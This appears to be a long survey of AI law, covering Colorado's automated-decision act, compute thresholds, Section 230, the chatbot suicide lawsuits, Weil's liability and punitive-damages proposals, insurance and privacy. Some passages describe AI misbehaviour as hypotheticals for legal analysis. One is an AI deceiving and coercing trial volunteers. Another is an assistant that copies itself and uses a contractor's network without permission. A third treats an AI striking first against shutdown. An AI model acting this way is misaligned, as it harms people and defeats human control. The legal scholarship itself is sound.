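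Under the 2024 act, companies that built or used "high-risk" AI systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They would also have had to assess their systems every year and tell the attorney general about any discrimination they found, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new act drops all of these duties and imposes different ones.

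Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies whenever software "materially influences" a "consequential decision," meaning one that affects a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome. A program that ranks job applicants can be covered even if a human recruiter makes the final choice.

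A company must give notice that it uses such software. If a decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The person can then ask to correct false personal data and to have a trained human review the decision, though the company has to offer that review only as far as is "commercially reasonable." The reviewer must have the power to change the decision and must look at the evidence instead of just accepting the software's output.

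The right to correction covers the applicant's data but not the score itself. An applicant can have a wrong date of birth changed, but can't demand a correction because the model gives too much weight to distance from work. Most of the problems Barocas and Selbst described involve no false fact about the applicant, so correcting the data would not help. Human review might help if the reviewer knows what to look for.

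Colorado's duties now follow from an unfavorable decision, whether or not the decision is fair. Older laws still govern discrimination, and the new act settles how courts should divide liability for it between developers and their customers under state law. Each company pays according to its own fault, and a developer is liable only if the customer used the software as the developer intended. Contracts that shift the cost of one company's discrimination onto the other are void.

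Enforcement may be weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, says that until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The act gives the state's law department $46,190 for its first year, which pays for less than half of one employee.

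Colorado's detailed rules were still not final in the autumn. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a first draft on August 11 and a hearing planned for October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that companies needed at least another twelve months. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this promise would not be binding.

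California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day, but they leave out more companies. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that they apply only to a business that has about $28 million in annual revenue, handles the data of 100,000 people or households, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. They also cover only decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Colorado's act has no minimum company size and covers nonprofits too. Neither state's rules depend on how large or capable the model is.

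### Why regulate compute?

A person who loses a job opportunity to bad software can complain afterward, and a court can order compensation. Catastrophic-risk researchers doubt such a remedy would be much use if a model helped someone release a dangerous virus. They want duties that apply before the harm, and preferably before anyone can use the model. At that point there are no decisions to examine, so lawmakers need another way to identify the models that deserve attention.

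*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, makes LawAI's fullest case for legal thresholds based on training compute. Larger models trained on more data have generally been more capable, and more capable models could do more damage, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. They may also have dangerous abilities that nobody expected. Compute is therefore a rough early indicator of risk.

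Compute also has practical advantages over data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. It is detectable, because training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that a supplier or a government can keep someone from having it. A chip in one company's data center is unavailable to everyone else, whereas anyone can copy a public algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, since engineers can count the chips, look up their speed and record how long they ran.

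Heim (2024) makes much the same case in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* and stresses timing. A developer has to plan its computing budget before training starts, so it knows roughly where a model will fall relative to a threshold. Heim also co-wrote the LawAI paper, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support.

### How to count to 10^25

Nobody needs to watch the chips to get a good estimate. For the usual kind of language model, training compute is about

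6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it reads in training. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

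6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but only a little over a third of California's, which is 10^26. Meta reported using a similar amount, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, to train the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware. If 16,000 chips can each do 10^15 operations a second, and the developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, the chips need about 65 days to do 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The regulator could compare this estimate with the company's electricity use or cloud computing bill, so a training run of this size would be difficult to hide.

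For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model far above the threshold.

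### What is a frontier model?

Which models count as "frontier" in the ordinary sense changes as models improve, but a statute needs something that a company's lawyers can apply on a particular day. Lawmakers have mostly chosen a number:

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biden executive order (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
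| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26, plus a training cost over $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, with further duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's definitions.

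California and the EU use compute thresholds differently. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model above that threshold still qualifies even if better ones make it look ordinary a year later. The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" instead of "frontier," and regulates general-purpose models based on whether their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that they do. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold.

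The EU's approach is closer to what people worry about, but it leaves more room for argument. Under the California statute, a company can settle most of the question with the formula above.

### The case against compute thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) examines whether a model becomes more dangerous at a particular amount of compute, and concludes that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper for policymakers by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, describes similar limitations but grants that compute is easy to measure and verify. Hooker led Cohere's research lab at the time, so the two papers aren't independent. Cohere also has a commercial interest in how governments regulate its products, but the technical objections still deserve an answer.

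The simplest one is that developers keep learning to get the same performance from less compute. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 1.8 × 10^25 in eight months and 0.9 × 10^25 in sixteen, which would put it below the EU threshold with the same abilities. DeepSeek-V3 was already far below the threshold and competed with some of the best models of its day.

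Meanwhile, the leading developers use more compute each year, so a fixed threshold also covers more models. Epoch AI had counted over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. A threshold can thus become too strict and too lax at once, because it imposes duties on companies for models that are no longer remarkable and misses newer, more efficient ones.

In 2025, LawAI commented on a draft report to California's governor, accepting that any threshold will become obsolete and arguing that lawmakers should make it quick and easy to update. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, a state agency has to recommend changes every year, but the legislature has to pass them. If a threshold covers too many models, it can be raised. Updating is less effective at dealing with more efficient models, because a threshold low enough to cover all of them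 would also cover many harmless ones.

The second difficulty is that developers also use compute after the initial training. They now use large amounts to train models further by trial and error, and a model can also produce better answers by working longer on each question. California counts later training toward its threshold. Neither California nor the EU counts the compute used to answer questions, so two models with the same training total could differ greatly in what they can do. A small model can also acquire some of a large model's abilities by training on its answers, which takes much less compute than training the large model did.

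Compute is also a poor measure of some risks. A small model trained on genetic data could be more useful for making a pathogen than a much larger chatbot, which is why the Biden order set a lower compute threshold for biology. Governor Newsom took a position close to the established field's when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether they were used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the same compute threshold but imposes lighter duties.

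Supporters of compute thresholds reply that critics expect too much of them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy, calls compute an "imperfect proxy for risk" and says it would be foolish to decide which models a company may release based on compute. It argues that the state should use compute as a first filter to choose which models need testing, then use the test results to determine what happens next. On this view, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold would face some testing and little else.

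That answer works well for harmless models above the line, but not for dangerous ones below it, which are never tested. How serious this problem is depends on how soon others can cheaply build what the largest developers have built. If that takes a few years, governments can study a danger in the large models first and prepare for it, but if it takes a few months, they may get a warning without enough time to prepare.

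A revenue or spending test avoids some of these problems because it applies to the company instead of the model. A company with over $500 million in revenue can afford compliance staff, and it remains covered when it finds a more efficient training method. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that coverage should depend mainly on a developer's total spending on AI research. In comments that year, LawAI preferred compute, combined with other measures, to tests based on the developer alone. A developer's revenue reveals little about what its models can do, and a laboratory that sells nothing would not meet a revenue test even if it had raised billions from investors.

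California ended up using both a compute threshold and a revenue test. The compute threshold determines which models are covered, and the revenue test reserves the heaviest duties for large companies. The revenue test protects start-ups and universities, but it also places lighter duties on a small company that trains a very dangerous model.

### What each trigger misses

By the formula, training a hiring program with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, about 17 million times less than the EU threshold. Many screening programs are simpler than that. No plausible compute threshold would cover them, because any threshold low enough to do so would also cover a large share of the world's software. Yet a program of this size could produce the 60% and 30% selection rates in the earlier example at hundreds of employers at once.

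Suppose a company trains the most capable model in the world and uses it only internally, to write code and design the next model. The model has rejected no applicants and set no insurance prices, so there are no selection rates on which to base a disparate impact claim. Colorado's act wouldn't apply either, because it requires a consequential decision about a person and excludes developers that keep a system for internal purposes or research. The act might not apply even after a public release, since it exempts a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid them. California's SB 53, by contrast, applies to a developer from the time it begins training a frontier model.

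A law can use both triggers. The EU AI Act has rules for hiring software of any size and separate rules for the largest models. If an employer screened applicants with a frontier model, the developer would have duties because of the model's compute, and both companies could have duties because the model affects hiring decisions.

Some systems would fall under neither kind of duty. A biology model trained with 10^23 FLOP and used only in a company's own laboratory makes no decisions about applicants or borrowers, and its training compute is one hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Biden order would have required the developer to report a model trained with slightly more compute, but the order has been revoked.

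## Who pays when an AI system or a platform causes harm?

Compute thresholds and notice rules apply whether or not anyone is hurt. When someone is, the usual American remedy is a tort suit, a civil claim for wrongful injury that doesn't depend on a contract. Mainstream technology-law scholars have written most about Section 230, the statute that blocks many such suits against online services, and more recently about chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to kill themselves. Catastrophic-risk researchers ask how the law could make a developer pay for a disaster that would bankrupt it or leave nobody able to sue.

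### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York case against Prodigy, an early online service. An anonymous user of one of Prodigy's message boards had accused an investment firm of fraud. Because Prodigy removed some offensive posts, the court treated it as a publisher, like a newspaper that chooses which letters to print. A rival service that didn't review posts had escaped liability in a similar case four years earlier, so the two rulings gave online companies a reason not to moderate at all.

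Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor, the neighbor can sue the user but not the site. Since a 1997 appeals court ruling in favor of AOL, most courts have applied this protection even when the service knew about the post and left it up. Another provision of the statute protects services that remove material in good faith. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal charges, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, certain claims about sex trafficking.

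A service loses the protection if it helped create the illegal content. In 2008, an appeals court ruled against a roommate-matching site because it had helped develop its users' profiles by requiring them to state their sex and sexual orientation.

Danielle Citron and Benjamin Wittes, a legal writer at the Brookings Institution, argued in *The Internet Will Not Break* (2017) that courts had stretched the law to protect sites that invite abuse, such as sites that collect nude photographs posted without consent. They proposed protecting a service only if it takes reasonable steps to prevent or address unlawful uses. A large social network would have to do more than a local blog. Their proposal would in effect replace a nearly automatic defense with something close to a negligence test.

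Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, made the best-known case for the existing rule in *Why Section 230 Is Better Than the First Amendment* (2019). Section 230 usually lets a judge dismiss a lawsuit over users' posts at the start. The First Amendment would eventually defeat many of these lawsuits, but only after the service had paid to litigate them. A "reasonable steps" test often depends on evidence about what the company did, so even a careful service could face a long case. Many services would probably delete lawful posts to avoid the expense.

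The 2018 exception for sex trafficking partly supports Goldman's side. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the vote in Congress, and by early 2021 federal prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once. But the law made services liable for a particular kind of content without protecting those that took reasonable steps, so it was a poor test of what Citron and Wittes proposed. Their argument is also about people who have no other remedy because whoever posted the material is anonymous or has no money.

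### From posts to product design

Plaintiffs have avoided this dispute by suing over how a service works. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men who died in a car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. They said users believed Snapchat would reward them for going over 100 miles an hour. An appeals court allowed the case to proceed because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from publishing users' posts.

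An appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge," which encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out. TikTok had not made the video, but the court reasoned that recommending it was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect, and revived part of the suit. The court relied on a recent First Amendment case in which the Supreme Court had described a platform's selection and arrangement of posts as the platform's own expression.

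This reasoning is flawed because publishers always choose what to print. If each choice turned other people's words into the platform's own speech, Section 230 would protect few services that moderate, even though Congress wrote it to encourage moderation. In 2025, another appeals court reached a decision that is hard to reconcile with the first, refusing to hold Facebook liable for an algorithm that had allegedly helped radicalize the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church.

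### The chatbot cases

A chatbot writes its own replies, so its developer has a much harder time attributing the words to somebody else. Section 230's two original sponsors have said they didn't mean it to cover generative AI.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself after months of conversations with one of the company's chatbots. The company relied mainly on the First Amendment, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. She also let product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas in the conversations. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

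OpenAI is the main defendant in the newer cases. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reported that Florida had sued the company and that courts had rejected Section 230 immunity for chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google launch. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps.

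Other suits involve suicide or medical advice. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's health advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Another family alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept their daughter alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

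In all of these cases the injured person was the user. A suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University is closer to what catastrophic-risk researchers worry about, because the alleged misuse of a model hurt other people. The plaintiff claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's answer that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. LawAI's April 2026 commentary "Tarasoff Meets the AI Age" takes its title from the 1976 California case that required psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten.

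### Gabriel Weil's proposal

The leading liability proposal on the catastrophic-risk side comes from Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro University's law school who previously worked on climate law. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Weil first posted in 2024, proposes combining strict liability, compulsory insurance and an unusual kind of punitive damages. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a Harvard talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), describes the same combination and lists Weil as a senior fellow at LawAI.

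Weil thinks negligence law makes it too hard for victims to win compensation. A plaintiff normally has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and this may be impossible if nobody knows how to make an advanced model safe. Courts also tend to examine how carefully someone carried out a dangerous activity, not whether they should have done it at all. After a road accident, for example, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

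Strict liability avoids the problem because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can cause serious harm even when everyone is careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* adds the handling of nuclear waste. Judges could extend the category to some AI systems without new legislation, but Weil doesn't expect them to unless they become much more worried about AI.

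Strict liability has little effect on a developer that expects no accidents, so Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* also proposes mandatory insurance. The required coverage would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, as predicted before training and measured before release. A company could go ahead only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. The insurer would lose money by underestimating the danger, so it should be more cautious than an optimistic founder.

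### A billion-dollar award for a small accident

Even a fully insured developer could not pay for the worst disasters, and a dead population could not sue. Weil's answer is to charge for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 0.001% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe:

- Accident: 1% × $50 million = $0.5 million
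- Catastrophe: 0.001% × $1 trillion = $10 million
- Total expected harm: $10.5 million

If the catastrophe would put the developer out of reach, a court can collect only for the accident. Ordinary compensation of $50 million gives the developer an expected bill of $0.5 million, less than 5% of the harm it is risking. To make the expected bill equal the expected harm, the award has to satisfy

1% × award = $10.5 million,

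so the award must be $1.05 billion. The victims' compensation is $50 million, and the other $1 billion is punitive damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen.

This works only if the accident and the catastrophe have a common cause. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and several hundred become ill. A developer that worked to prevent this kind of deception would probably also make its systems less likely to deceive people for a more dangerous purpose. If the system had instead mixed up two addresses, fixing the error would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so Weil would add little or nothing to the compensation.

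In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil pointed out that in almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost through a death, but nobody can recover the value of the life to the person who died. A quick and painless extinction would leave no relatives, so the damages would be zero if the rule were applied strictly. Weil doubts that a court would apply it that strictly, but he would like legislatures to change it.

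### Would the Constitution allow it?

The Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the Due Process Clause. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a couple won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from an insurer that had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against them. The Court struck down the punitive award as excessive (Sharkey 2003). It added that few awards would be valid if the punitive damages were ten or more times the compensation. Calandrillo (2012) calls this threshold arbitrary, because the damages needed to deter harmful conduct may be much higher.

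The punitive damages in the example are 20 times the compensatory damages. If they were 9 times as large instead, they would fall to $450 million and the total award to $500 million. The developer's expected liability would then be 1% of that total, or $5 million, which is less than half of the expected harm.

Some precedent supports Weil's approach to punitive damages. In 1993, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that would include almost everyone hurt in a global catastrophe. Weil's approach would also require states to drop their general requirement that punitive damages involve malice or recklessness.

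Weil grants that courts are unlikely to make these changes and looks to legislatures. A statute could remove the malice requirement, and it would warn companies about what they might owe, which is one of the Supreme Court's main concerns. A legislature could strengthen the case for large awards by setting a comparable civil penalty, because the court compares punitive awards with such penalties. Even then, a 20-to-1 award might not survive. And by Weil's own account, recent legislative reforms of tort law have almost always made it harder to sue.

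### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

The $1.05 billion depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure well. Small changes in them have large effects:

| Chance of the $50 million accident | Chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe | Expected harm | Award needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| 1% | 0.001% | $10.5 million | $1.05 billion |
| 1% | 0.01% | $100.5 million | $10.05 billion |
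| 0.1% | 0.001% | $10.05 million | $10.05 billion |

Weil expects each side to call experts and the jury to choose between them. The jury would have to decide what this developer should have thought about this system when releasing it, not estimate the chance that AI in general will destroy humanity. Individual juries could be far off without ruining the incentive, as long as their errors balanced out.

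Juries' errors may not cancel out. If half of all juries put the catastrophe's share of the award ten times too high and half put it ten times too low, the average is about five times too high, because the overestimates add far more dollars than the underestimates remove. Weil's better argument is that regulation needs even more knowledge, because a regulator has to know both how large the risk is and what a company should do about it, while a jury only has to estimate the risk.

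If small accidents are rare, as in the last row of the table, the developer faces fewer suits, so each award must be much larger, perhaps larger than the developer can pay. The hardest developer to deter would be one whose system is dangerous but seldom makes visible mistakes. Companies might also learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil accepts both points and says that other policies would be needed if near misses turn out to be unlikely.

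### When the developer can't pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it could not pay what a court orders. Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School argues that such defendants are a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. In an example from 2026, Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, considers a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns below add the cost of each program to the expected loss, first for the company under strict liability and then for society:

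| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Company's expected total | Society's expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the basic one is best for the company, because it can't lose more than its $5 billion. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts accepted the advanced program as reasonable care, the company would pay only $50 million for that program, compared with $60 million for the basic one.

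Ramakrishnan says negligence also gives the company an incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, but on these figures the incentive is too weak. If courts required that program, the company would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million instead of $200 million. So negligence improves on strict liability here only if courts require less than society needs.

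Compulsory insurance would help under strict liability. If the company had to buy $10 billion of cover on top of its own $5 billion, at a premium equal to the expected claims, $15 billion would be at stake and the advanced program would become the cheapest, at $125 million. The comprehensive program becomes the cheapest only when more than $37.5 billion is at stake. On AXRP, Weil said that current policies cover at most around $10 billion.

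Ramakrishnan also objects that strict liability would discourage developers from releasing useful models whose benefits go mostly to the public. For example, a developer might be held liable because its model taught someone to program and the student later used those skills to break into other people's accounts. Goldman defends Section 230 on similar grounds, arguing that open forums benefit people who never appear in court. Weil responds to the insolvency problem by combining strict liability with insurance and punitive damages, which are meant to reach harm that strict liability alone would miss.

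Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about what negligence law can do. Weil claims that courts can't use it to question the decision to release a model. Ramakrishnan cites cases in which courts accepted that selling a product at all could be negligent. Ramakrishnan also found no AI company that had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. This evidence is a good answer to Weil, but it is less clear that juries would judge release decisions well when the expected benefits are large and the risk is one in a million.

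The dispute goes back to a 2024 article in Lawfare by Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who saw tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Ramakrishnan has since added that fear of lawsuits can discourage a company from testing its models, because the results may become evidence against it. This applies under strict liability too and is a strong reason not to rely on lawsuits alone.

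### Who would insure a catastrophe?

AI companies already have trouble buying cover for much smaller losses. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for possible litigation. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and they have few reliable records for AI. Insurers have still shown some interest. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues wrote *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024) for LawAI with staff of the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa.

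One way to raise more money is to make developers insure each other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a nonprofit insurer that the frontier companies would own jointly. The insurer would also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if the disaster happens. The rest of the industry would pay any remaining damages. A proposal published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) likewise makes frontier companies jointly liable for whatever the responsible company can't pay, modeled on the state associations that cover customers of failed insurers. Each company would then have a financial reason to watch its competitors' safety practices.

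The sums could still be too small. The Oxford proposal cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, more than any group of companies could pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) therefore proposes making the government the insurer and charging each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate that risk in surveys designed to reward honest answers. Developers would owe the fee even if no accident happened, so the plan could work without near misses. But it would have to produce a credible price for a disaster that has never occurred, and developers would have a large financial stake in the estimates.

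In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that broad strict liability could greatly increase what potential victims pay to insure against injury. If the gain in safety is smaller than that increase, they would be better off under negligence. This seems to matter most for common, modest injuries, and less for a catastrophe that ordinary insurance wouldn't cover anyway.

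### Could the developer have foreseen it?

OpenAI claims that it could not have known about the Florida gunman's plans. Negligence law generally excuses a defendant that could not have foreseen the harm. This defense will be a common problem with AI agents, and it looks stronger the more unpredictable the agent is.

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have predicted this particular mistake. Abungu would have judges decide whether the developer owed the patient a duty of care by asking the broader question of whether such agents can foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. The jury would still consider the details when deciding whether the developer had been careless and whether the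 harm was too remote.

The justification is that developers chose to build unpredictable systems, often accepting less understanding of a model in return for better performance. They should not benefit from that choice in court. Abungu takes this idea partly from work by Andrew Selbst, who cowrote *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. The argument's weakness is that there may be no known way to build an equally capable model that is easy to understand. The developer's choice would then be whether to release the model at all, which returns to the disagreement between Weil and Ramakrishnan.

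### Which AI did it?

Foreseeability doesn't help much if the victim can't identify a defendant. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, describe an AI assistant that offers to improve a user's slow internet connection. The user taps "Yes", and the assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Together they end up using a defense contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the plan.

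Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to trace every AI action to a responsible human. They call this "thin" identity and doubt it will be enough once agents work for long periods without supervision. The law would then also need "thick" identity, a way to sort agents into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty affects the agents that caused the harm.

Their solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, so each action would lead back to a registered human owner. Its AI managers would need money and compute to pursue their goals, and would lose some of both if the company had to pay damages. They would therefore have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, and to stop those agents from breaking the law. (Designers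 could also build the agents to obey the law in the first place, as in law-following AI.)

The A-corp could bring back the insolvency problem, because an owner could give the riskiest work to an A-corp with almost no money, much as companies already use thinly funded subsidiaries. The plan would probably need minimum capital or compulsory insurance. Many established scholars would also resist the premise. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, has argued that the question for law is how to divide rights and duties among the humans involved.

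Salib and Goldstein had already made a bolder argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). If humans and a powerful AI have conflicting goals, and humans can shut it down whenever they like, each side may do best by attacking first, even though both would be better off at peace. If the AI could own property, make contracts and sue, it could gain more from trade than from conflict, and it would have something to lose. The argument applies whether or not AIs are conscious, but only if humans have something the AI wants to buy and the AI can't simply ignore the courts.

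### What each side could borrow

Weil's plan depends on small accidents that lead to lawsuits, and mainstream scholars are already working on a growing number of these cases. The suits against OpenAI may produce internal records of safety tests and release decisions, which would also help anyone trying to estimate larger risks. The suits may also lead to new legal rules. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a human did it, such as encouraging a suicide. The same rule could apply to an agent that steals money or attacks a computer network.

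Weil worries that a federal AI law might displace state tort suits, and wants any such law to say expressly that it doesn't. The history of Section 230 is also relevant here, because scholars who have studied it for decades know how broadly courts can read a short sentence that limits liability.

Mainstream technology-law scholarship could make more use of compulsory insurance. A family that wins a lawsuit against a small chatbot company may collect very little, and the company won't always have a partner as rich as Google that the family can also sue.

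It could also use Weil's arithmetic for harms that victims rarely notice. Suppose a data broker does $2,000 of harm to each of 1,000 people, and only one in twenty finds out and sues. The total harm is $2 million, but there are only 50 lawsuits, so the broker would have to pay $40,000 in each to bear the full cost. Of that, $2,000 would be compensation and $38,000 would be punitive damages, a ratio of 19 to 1, so privacy lawyers would face almost the same constitutional problem as Weil.

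## What may companies collect, and what must they disclose?

Lawsuits over AI often depend on what a company knew about its users and its models. Privacy scholars mostly want to limit what companies know about people, while catastrophic-risk researchers want companies to tell governments and the public more about what they have built. These aims conflict only when the researchers also ask companies to watch their users for signs of dangerous misuse.

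### Why scholars gave up on notice and consent

American privacy law long relied on notice and consent. A company publishes a policy describing what it collects, and anyone who keeps using the service counts as having agreed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against a company that breaks its own promises, so a company that promises little is fairly safe from enforcement.

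Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in 2008 that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the sites they visited. Daniel Solove argued in 2013 that even people who read the policies can't judge the harm from one disclosure, because it depends on what other companies later combine it with. For example, a record of vitamin purchases seems harmless, but someone could use it to infer a pregnancy. Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum added in 2014 that a company can use data from people who consent to make predictions about those who refuse.

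Some services don't even give users clear notice of their terms. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that the sign-up and chat screens of Grok, xAI's chatbot, didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The ruling was about a clause on where users must sue, so it didn't decide whether users had agreed to any use of their data.

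### Solove's taxonomy and the case against it

For most of the twentieth century, scholars tried to define privacy, for example as a right to be let alone or as control over personal information. Solove thought every definition was too broad or too narrow. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), he listed 16 activities that cause privacy problems, in four groups:

- **Collection** covers surveillance and interrogation.
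- **Processing** includes combining records, storing them insecurely and using them for a new purpose.
- **Dissemination** includes breaking a confidence, exposing someone and blackmail.
- **Invasion** covers intruding on people and interfering with their personal decisions.

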